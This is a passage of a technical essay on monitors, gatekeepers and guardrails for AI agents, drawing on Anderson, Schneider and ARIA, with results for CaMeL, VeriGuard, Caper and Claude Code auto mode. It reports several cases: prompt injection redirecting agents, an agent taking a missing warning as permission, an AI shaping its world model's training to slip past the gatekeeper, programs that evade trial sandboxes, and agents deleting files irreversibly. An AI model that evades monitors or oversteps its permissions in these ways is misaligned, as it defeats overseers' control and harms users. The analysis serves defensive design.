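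Suppose an AI agent in a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and the condition of the pipe behind it is uncertain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the valve opens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The pipe is worn | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| The pipe is cracked | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 2.8 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 5 percent would let the agent open the valve. A more cautious guardrail uses the risk under the hypothesis with the largest product. That hypothesis is the worn pipe, with a risk of 20 percent, so this guardrail keeps the valve closed.

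A short calculation shows when the cautious figure is a valid bound. Let D be the data, a the action, h* the true hypothesis and h′ the one with the largest product. Then

P(h* | D) × P(harm | a, h*) ≤ P(h′ | D) × P(harm | a, h′).

If h* is at least as plausible as h′, so that P(h* | D) ≥ P(h′ | D), it follows that

P(harm | a, h*) ≤ P(harm | a, h′).

In the example, the 20 percent bound is correct if the pipe is sound or worn. If the pipe is cracked, the real risk is 90 percent and the bound is wrong, because the true hypothesis is less plausible than the one the guardrail used.

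The bound assumes that the true hypothesis is among the model's hypotheses and that the data have made it plausible enough. With enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the true hypothesis normally becomes the most plausible one. This may not happen for an AI agent, because its surroundings change, partly through its own actions. The bound also assumes that the model calculates the probabilities correctly and finds the hypothesis with the largest product among a vast number of candidates.

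The posterior probabilities usually can't be calculated exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how neural networks can approximate them and get closer to the correct values with more training. This is a guarantee in the limit, which corresponds to verifier level 6 or 7. Level 8 would require a proven bound on the error that remains when the guardrail makes its decision.

LawZero published a more complete theory in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals. In the paper itself, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio's team defines a guardrail that compares the risk of giving an output with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in log-odds, L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the output if

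L(probability of harm with the output) − L(probability of harm without it) ≥ α.

People choose the threshold α and should set it low enough to allow for errors in the estimates. If α is 0.69, for example, the guardrail blocks any output that doubles the odds of harm, whether the probability rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 10 percent to 18 percent.

A limit on the risk from each output doesn't by itself limit the total risk. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a row, and each raises the log-odds of harm by 0.6 compared with doing nothing at that moment. All ten pass, but together they multiply the odds of harm by about 400, which raises a probability of one in 10,000 to about 4 percent.

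People also decide what counts as harm and can describe it in ordinary language. This is far easier than writing a formula, but a learned model then has to interpret the specification. The model can account for several interpretations at once, so the guardrail can act cautiously when they conflict.

Bengio's team notes that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an output is itself risky. A guardrail that controls an agent's actions also needs a conservative default action to replace any action it rejects. The fallback serves this purpose in the Simplex architecture, but the guardrail's mathematics does not supply a default action. In the chemical plant, keeping the valve closed may be the right default on most days but disastrous if pressure is building up behind it.

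In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that it is possible to build AI systems without hidden goals. Even if he is right, such a system could give wrong estimates.

A guardrail's effect also depends on how it connects to the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that was handling an appeal to restore a video and planned to file a dispute. The agent consulted a guardrail called SafePred, which predicted no risk. It then concluded that all the conditions for filing were satisfied and went ahead, although a prediction of no risk does not establish that the conditions were met. SafePred only advised the agent, which made the final decision. This is a single example with a different guardrail from LawZero's, but it shows how an agent can treat the absence of a warning as permission.

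Bengio's guardrail resembles an envelope because it can supervise any agent, including one that nobody understands. But the system's safety depends on the accuracy of a large learned model. Saying that the model is accurate is a claim about its behaviour, and current neural network verifiers cannot prove anything comparable about a model of that size.

### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA's program was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and so build a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was achievable. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on applications. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning that the workflow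 needed.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, so there was less reason to pay a dedicated team to develop them. He also says ARIA would probably not have selected any of the applicants.

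According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, the agency then dropped its planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes. The original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than giving people access to a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved wrong. The existing projects continued to their planned end. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

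Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Ammann writes in the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI systems produce formally verified software and hardware. It has moved the £18 million to tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models and proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

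This brings the program closer to the defense projects. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS program as evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The main obstacle to repeating HACMS on a larger scale was the cost of the proofs, which Ammann expects AI to reduce. ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Another call for proposals opened in September 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, a separate team will attack each verified system to test it.

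The new projects could produce better envelopes, especially if AI makes proofs practical for ordinary software. They are much less likely to show whether anyone can write an accurate enough world model of an electricity grid or a clinical trial. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller among possible later uses. The program is due to end in late 2027, and when she published the plan, ARIA had not decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

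## Gatekeepers tested against the reference monitor's three requirements

A gatekeeper can stop only the actions it checks. The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any user could write a program that tried to read files above their clearance, so the operating system had to protect files from the programs it ran. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on this problem, including three requirements that apply to any mechanism that checks what another program does, such as a gatekeeper.

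### Anderson's requirements

The panel recommended a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor consults a table of permissions and refuses anything that the table doesn't allow. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. A mechanism that does this job must be:

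1. always invoked, so that no access escapes the check;
2. tamper-proof, so that the programs under its control cannot change it;
3. small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. His example is GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read or print something had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that protection switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and test attackers had broken into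 it several times.

Anderson writes that if a team of attackers finds no way into a system, the only conclusion is that nobody knows how secure it is. By that standard, the Red Team's failure to break out of its partition in the HACMS tests would have been little evidence of security without the proofs about the kernel.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still be unable to enforce a particular rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that check each step of a program before it runs and stop the program if that step would break a rule. Such a monitor has access to the program's past steps and its next one, but not to later steps or to steps the program might have taken instead. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that any violating run breaks after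 finitely many steps.

For example, a monitor can enforce the rule "never send a message after reading a file". It only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, stop the program at its first attempt to send anything.

A monitor that sees only one run of a program cannot exactly enforce the rule "never reveal anything about the file". Suppose the program reads the file and then sends the word "yes". Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, which the monitor cannot see. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that forbids all messages after the program reads the file, but this also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

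A monitor also can't enforce liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually, such as "every customer who pays gets the service". However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so the monitor never detects a definite violation. It can block everything the seller tries to do after taking the money except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

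A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, because it cannot stop everything it watches. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt a program, but it cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, halting a car's software does not stop the car when it is moving, so Simplex needs a fallback.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more broadly than Schneider does, to mean the most important requirements of any kind. Their specifications may even compare different possible runs, as the rule about revealing nothing does. A gatekeeper that certifies an AI before deployment could in principle prove that the AI meets such a specification, because a proof can cover every run. Schneider excludes theorem provers from his result for this reason. A gatekeeper that checks individual actions can use its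 world model to predict their effects, but it usually cannot predict what an unverified network will choose next, so it needs something like the recoverable set in Simplex.

### Which actions pass the check

Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including obscure ways deep inside the program. The same problem arises in guaranteed-safe AI, but for everything an AI can do. Its proposals require the verifier to approve every output, but Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how to confine the AI so that no output bypasses the verifier. Whoever builds the system has to find every way the AI can affect the world and put the check in each one.

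The most obvious path by which a language-model agent acts is the tool call, a request to other software such as an email program or a database. The call names the tool and its inputs, and a conventional program executes it, so designers have a natural place for a check.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that software enforces on an agent. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec intercepts the agent's main loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. These checks cover every action the agent takes through the loop, but not actions it might take by another route.

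*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a system called CaMeL that also checks where the inputs of a tool call came from. It protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a Python program. Another reads the untrusted material but cannot call any tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and applies a security policy before each tool call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague, and an attacker has hidden a different address in the meeting notes. Because the interpreter has recorded that this address came from the notes, the policy can forbid sending the minutes there.

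A rule about the origin of data is stricter than the rule "never reveal anything", which makes it a safety property that a monitor can enforce. The protection depends on a correct interpreter and a policy that covers the right tools.

An agent also affects the world through the text that people read. A gatekeeper can hold back a reply, but its effect depends on what the reader does with it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. CaMeL does not solve this problem either. It may stop a malicious email from redirecting a payment, but the email can still cause the model that reads it to produce a false summary. If the user believes the summary and makes the payment personally, the agent has made no forbidden tool call.

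Code is harder still to check, because one approved action can set off many unchecked ones. When an AgentSpec agent tries to run a Python program, the rules can check only the program's text. One rule looks for programs that contact a website outside an approved list and then print or save what they receive. Wang and colleagues concede that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate. If the agent saves a program that another computer runs the next day, the program's actions bypass AgentSpec and go unchecked unless that computer has its own check.

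Anderson thought the Air Force could share existing machines securely if users could only submit database queries and not write their own programs. An agent that can only choose from a short list of tools is likewise much easier to supervise than one that writes and runs code, but writing code is one of the main uses of agents.

Designers may also exempt some actions from checking on purpose. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that the company MSBAI built for work such as aerodynamic simulation and monitoring objects in orbit. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every "consequential" action against hard limits before it takes effect, and an established physics program or algorithm makes the final decision. Someone has to decide which actions are consequential. By Anderson's reasoning, any component whose actions skip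 the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny.

A sound design can still fail if it is misconfigured. For example, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its AI models had reached the systems of outside organisations from misconfigured test environments.

### What the monitored system can influence

A kernel such as seL4 can prevent an agent from overwriting the gatekeeper's memory. Schneider adds that a monitor's inputs must correspond to what the program is doing. Memory protection alone cannot ensure this, so an agent that can distort those inputs could evade the monitor without altering it.

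Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe a system whose policy check has a formal proof but whose inputs do not. A user writes a security request in ordinary language, such as "the agent cannot email anyone outside the company". A language model turns it into a policy, which is a short Python function, and a set of formal constraints. After a round of questions and tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

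{C_pre} p {C_post}.

The proof must show that if the conditions C_pre hold when the policy function p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work and tries again. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or after a set number of attempts, so an operator should check which happened.

While the agent is running, the function allows or denies each action. Another language model extracts the function's inputs, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's text. If this model misses a recipient, perhaps because injected text misled it, the function approves an incomplete list and still behaves as proved. Ordinary code could read the recipients directly from the tool call, but Miculicich and colleagues chose a language model because the information an agent provides is often unstructured.

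Some responses to a violation hand the decision back to the agent. AgentSpec can prompt the agent's own language model to reconsider an action, and VeriGuard can warn the agent and let it make a new plan. Neither response alone is tamper-proof, because an attacker who has misled the model once may do so again. Using a different language model as the judge is better, but Grosvenor and colleagues point out that it often shares the first model's weaknesses. AgentSpec can also refer the decision to the user, who may have to rely partly on the agent's explanation of its actions.

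In guaranteed-safe AI, the world model is another input that the AI can influence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could continue training while the system operates, in which case some of the new data would result from the AI's own actions. For example, a car that always brakes gently produces no data about hard braking on a wet road, so the model has to extrapolate to that case. The car can cause this bias unintentionally, but a much more capable AI could in principle choose its actions so that the model learns to approve something dangerous, without touching the gatekeeper's memory.

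Training the world model only on data that the AI had no part in producing would prevent this, but the model could become outdated. The AI's presence also changes how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that as human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would undermine safety estimates based on the vehicles' first million miles.

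Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They discuss a proposal to build computers from simple parts, including sensors and memory, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. A sensor could erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it, so that other components would no longer accept its readings. Such a sensor would be hard to corrupt, but it would still accurately report a scene that the AI had arranged to look safe.

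### How much people would have to analyse

The part of a gatekeeper that checks proofs easily meets Anderson's size requirement, since a few hundred lines of code are enough.

But the gatekeeper's decision also depends on the specification and the world model. A reference monitor's specification is its table of permissions, and it only has to look up whether program A may write to file B. A gatekeeper has to predict whether an action could injure someone, which it can't look up in a table.

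Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model of a self-driving car would include the car's other components, the people and objects around it and how they behave, the layout of the road, the time of day, the weather, and human preferences. They expect engineers to write some of these parts and machine learning to supply others. Nobody could test such a model completely, even if the checker that uses it had been proved correct down to its machine code.

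GURU has a similar division. Its rules engine compares values with explicit limits and can be fairly simple, but the final decision may come from a fluid-dynamics program. Engineers trust such programs mainly because their results have agreed with experiments. That agreement is good evidence that the programs are accurate under conditions like those in the experiments, but it isn't the complete analysis Anderson required.

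Dalrymple and colleagues argue that analysing a world model may still be easier than analysing the AI itself. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the axioms of geometry are simpler than a program that proves theorems from them. This is a good reason to prefer a gatekeeper to a direct proof about a large network. However, the rules of chess are complete because people invented the game, and traffic has no comparably complete set of rules. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether the world model is easier to analyse may depend on the field.

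For some tasks, the whole mechanism could be small. Dalrymple and colleagues give as examples a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens. These specifications are close to tables of permissions, so the gatekeeper needs little or no model of the outside world. The task grows quickly with a more ambitious specification. For example, a synthesiser that must refuse *every* sequence that could help make something harmful needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

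### What the agent systems achieve in tests

"Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security" reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of task success comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as language models get better at writing code and planning.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on another set of attacks, including prompt injections and false entries in the agent's memory. They compared it with a guardrail that receives the same information but just uses a language model to judge whether an action breaks the policy. Both reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. The table shows averages over four types of attack, in percent, for language models from 2025.

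| Model | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed, no attack or defence | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, guardrail | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 76.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
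| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard interferes less with the agent's work than the guardrail does. With VeriGuard and Claude Sonnet 4, the agent's task completion rate under attack was still about 15 percentage points lower than with no attack and no defence. The comparison does not show how much VeriGuard reduces task completion when nobody is attacking, which is the normal situation for most users.

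These results also make it hard to judge the proof's value. The guardrail stopped every attack without a proof, and when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof should matter most for cases missing from the tests, since it covers every input that satisfies the stated conditions.

Much of the loss in task success depends on what happens after the policy rejects an action. Miculicich and colleagues tried five responses with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

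| Response | Attacks that succeed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0 | 0 |
| Block the action | 0 | 38.1 |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0 | 44.6 |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 11.9 | 62.1 |
| Warn the agent and block the tool call | 0 | 63.3 |

A warning lets the agent look for another way to do the task, which makes it more useful, but only blocking enforces the policy.

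AgentSpec's evidence comes from experiments with hand-written rules. In tests with household robots, agents without rules carried out up to 79 percent of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules they carried out none, and their success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The pouring rule permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it is safe by default but also blocks harmless requests its author didn't think of.

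The results for code were more mixed. The agent wrote 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the other 89, 58 did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. The rules missed the remaining 31, including 22 that might leak information through side channels such as timing. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so unfamiliar risks would probably be harder to catch.

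GURU's main results measure usefulness. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. Their design also scored higher at estimating the risk of collisions in orbit than language models trained for that task. These results suggest that keeping the final decision away from learned models doesn't have to make a system less capable. They don't measure how often an unsafe action would get past the rules engine.

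Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code but only 71 percent of the hazardous robot tasks. They prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules did so in all eight. A person can review such rules before use, and VeriGuard depends on this kind of review. Miculicich and colleagues state that its proof is sound only if the user confirms that the constraints match the user's intent, because a language model wrote them and may have made mistakes.

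## Recoverable errors and irreversible actions

When a gatekeeper wrongly blocks an action, the agent may fail its task. When it wrongly allows one, the damage depends on whether anything can still correct the mistake. A car that accelerates towards a distant wall for a tenth of a second can still brake, but an agent that publishes a patient's medical record cannot make it private again.

### How much error a margin absorbs

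The *recoverability margin* is the distance or time left before the fallback can no longer save the system. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is heading towards a wall 100 metres away, the margin is 60 metres.

The neural network driving the car can also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and a monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. The monitor doesn't know what the network will do before the next check, so it has to assume full acceleration. In that time the car travels

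20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres

and reaches 20.2 metres per second. It then needs 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.8 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act at a gap of 2.01 + 40.8 = 42.8 metres.

At this speed, the worst possible command uses up only 2.8 metres of margin before the next check. If the car started 100 metres from the wall, the network could command full acceleration for 19 cycles in a row before the switch had to brake. The car would still stop in time, and the monitor would not need to detect the cause of the acceleration.

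A large enough margin can also absorb errors in the model. If the road allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 51.0 metres to stop from 20.2 metres per second, so the switch has to act at 53.0 metres. A switch set to 42.8 metres acts about 10 metres too late, and in the worst case the car hits the wall at 9 metres per second. Engineers who expect such roads can set the switch to 53.0 metres. The car then brakes earlier than necessary on a good road, which reduces performance somewhat but is still safe.

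The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of aircraft could circle on separate paths until a person intervenes. A software agent can usually stop at any moment, but stopping doesn't reverse what it has already done.

### Actions that leave no margin

An action is *irreversible* if no available fallback can restore an acceptable state. This depends on what people have prepared and what outcome they would accept, so the same action can be irreversible in some situations but not others.

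Deleting a file is a minor mistake if there is a backup, but the loss is permanent if the agent deletes the only copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Among cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved permanent harm and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. Both shares are probably lower among all mistakes, since people are less likely to report those they fixed in seconds.

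A sender may be able to delete a message from a server, but the recipient may already have read it. A correction restores an acceptable state if the message gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it revealed a company's plans to a competitor. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a stricter rule that classes every intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

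The owner of a leaked password has a short time to replace it before anyone uses it, but a leaked medical record or unpublished design can't be replaced, so the leak is immediately irreversible.

An agent that mistakenly buys 1,000 shares at $50 can sell them. If the price is then $49.90, the mistake costs $100 plus fees. If the price has fallen to $40 before anyone notices, it costs $10,000. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls an action compensable if another action can offset it at some loss, such as a cancellation fee. A cancellation fee is usually known in advance, but the loss on a trade is not. The owner has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. If nobody wants to buy the shares, the trade may be irreversible.

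An irreversible action has a margin of zero because nothing can save the system once the action has run. The car's margin shrinks to zero gradually, so the monitor can track it, but a secret can become public in a single step. Protecting the secret therefore depends entirely on predicting the effects of an action before it runs.

### What each check has to predict

The table compares the monitor in the car with a gate that decides whether an agent may send a confidential file.

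| | Braking car | Sending a confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must know | position, speed, braking power and maximum acceleration | what the file contains, who will receive it, what they might do with it and what the user wanted |
| How far ahead it must predict | one cycle and the stop, about 4 seconds | until the file can no longer do harm, possibly years |
| Cost of a bad decision by the network or agent | a few metres of margin | all the harm, unless the gate blocks it |
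| Cost of an error by the check | early braking, or a crash if the error exceeds the buffer | a blocked legitimate task, or all the harm |

The car's monitor can be designed for the worst command the network could issue, because that command is tolerable for a tenth of a second. This doesn't work for a gate on confidential files, because the worst result of sending one is always unacceptable. A gate designed for the worst case would block every file, including one the user wants to send to an accountant. The gate has to evaluate each case, which requires information about what the user intended.

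The long horizon is also hard to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues propose limiting how long a guarantee has to last. This works for a system that can end each period in a safe state, but a leaked file keeps causing harm after the period ends.

Either check can fail if its model is wrong, as in the slippery road example. But engineers can measure a car's brakes on many surfaces and add a buffer for the worst one. A gate either allows an action or blocks it, and if its model of who will receive a file is wrong, no buffer can make up for the error.

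### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A gate catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless ones. On average it lets through

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful actions

and stops

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless ones.

A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would therefore suffer one harmful action about every ten days. If those actions are irreversible, the losses accumulate. The blocked actions would also include about 20 false alarms for every real danger, even though the gate is right about 98 percent of the time.

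Existing gates miss more than this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature of the company's programming agent in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The model first quickly flags anything suspicious, then reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them. The table applies Anthropic's measured error rates to the same 10,000 actions.

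| Gate | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gate | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 200 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 |

The second stage makes the agent far more convenient but lets more harmful actions through. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

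*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, reports a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because auto mode does not check some file edits. The test used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about which things the agent should change or how risky the change was. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the gate missed 81 percent of the harmful actions and blocked 20 percent of the harmless ones. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the language model. Such difficult requests are a poor guide to everyday error rates, but the test shows that a gate's accuracy on the actions it checks can overstate the protection it gives.

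Using the strict gate only for irreversible actions could reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 actions would be irreversible. If all 10 harmful actions were among those 80, the hypothetical gate would stop only one or two harmless actions instead of 200. The system would still need a working way to undo any harmful actions among the other 9,920.

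This depends on sorting the actions correctly. A language model made Anthropic's estimate by looking at each call in isolation. Waghmare and Sufi listed 536 tools that agents can use, with a reversibility class for each. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list, and 67 were more severe. The disagreements often came from different assumptions about, for example, whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it.

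### Trying an action before committing to it

Staging creates a margin by running an action where its effects can still be undone and making them permanent only after a check. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for shell commands, the text commands coding agents use to run programs. One of the paper's examples is `make clean && make`, which is normally used to delete old build files and then rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

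For each command, Caper works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. A language model compares a summary of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the command's output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

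Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a seemingly useful tool also deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They varied what information the approving model received:

| Information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (%) | Harmless twins blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6 | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
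| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The model prevented most of the harm when it had to predict a command's effects, but it also blocked most of the harmless counterparts. It could tell harmful cases from harmless ones when it could see the effects. The difference between 3.9 and 7.8 percent is four tasks, too few to show that predicting effects prevents more harm than seeing them.

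On another 682 tasks that covered a wider range of dangers, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7 to 6.7 percent. The share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 48.6 percent. The approval step took about three seconds per command.

Staging still requires a reliable way to decide whether to keep an action's effects. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that restores a snapshot only if a command returns an error. If a command successfully deletes the wrong folder, it returns no error, and the system makes the deletion permanent.

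Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its mistakes. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, agents undid their mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid changes in 66. Of the other 36 tasks, 33 ended in harm, though a careful user might have rejected some of the harmful changes.

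Of the 682 broader tasks, 21.2 percent ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than with no protection. Wu and colleagues attribute this to passwords and other credentials that the agent had already sent, which no file system can take back.

Caper avoids this by switching off the network, but then the agent can't send a real email or payment during the trial. Engineers can record the attempted message and return a made-up reply, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but they still have to predict what the real recipient would do. A malicious program could also detect the trial environment and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it, or split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to Caper in these ways.

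### Undoing an action afterwards

An undo log records enough information to reverse an action later. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly. That state must have been saved completely, the agent must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

Even when these conditions hold, undoing a mistake can destroy other people's work, and the risk grows as they build on the change. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work in all four. When both had edited the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another experiment, an agent created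 a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the row.

The result can also depend on details that an agent is unlikely to check. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None restored text from a rich text editor. The command to close a tab is the same in every case. These differences are a problem for *Revisable by Design* (2026), which assigns each task a reversibility ratio that depends on its tools and is supposed to be known before the task begins.

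An undo also has to cover everything that depends on the old state. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files without restoring running programs leaves the two inconsistent. For example, a program may keep using settings from a file that no longer exists. The agent can have the same problem if its context still includes creating that file. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context together with its environment, but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them.

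Before an agent acts, POLAR searches a handwritten list of tools for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed action, much as the monitor in the Simplex architecture checks that the fallback can still recover. It scores each step from 0 to 1, subtracting for losses such as cancellation fees, and the weakest step determines the sequence's score. If that score is below 0.8, POLAR blocks the proposed action. The sequence is a plausible plan, but Kang and colleagues caution that it does not prove recovery will succeed.

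In simulated customer service tests with six language models in three industries, POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. For airlines, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For shops, however, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A likely reason is that customers sometimes want an irreversible action, and a rule based only on reversibility blocks it anyway. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

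### Delays and spending limits

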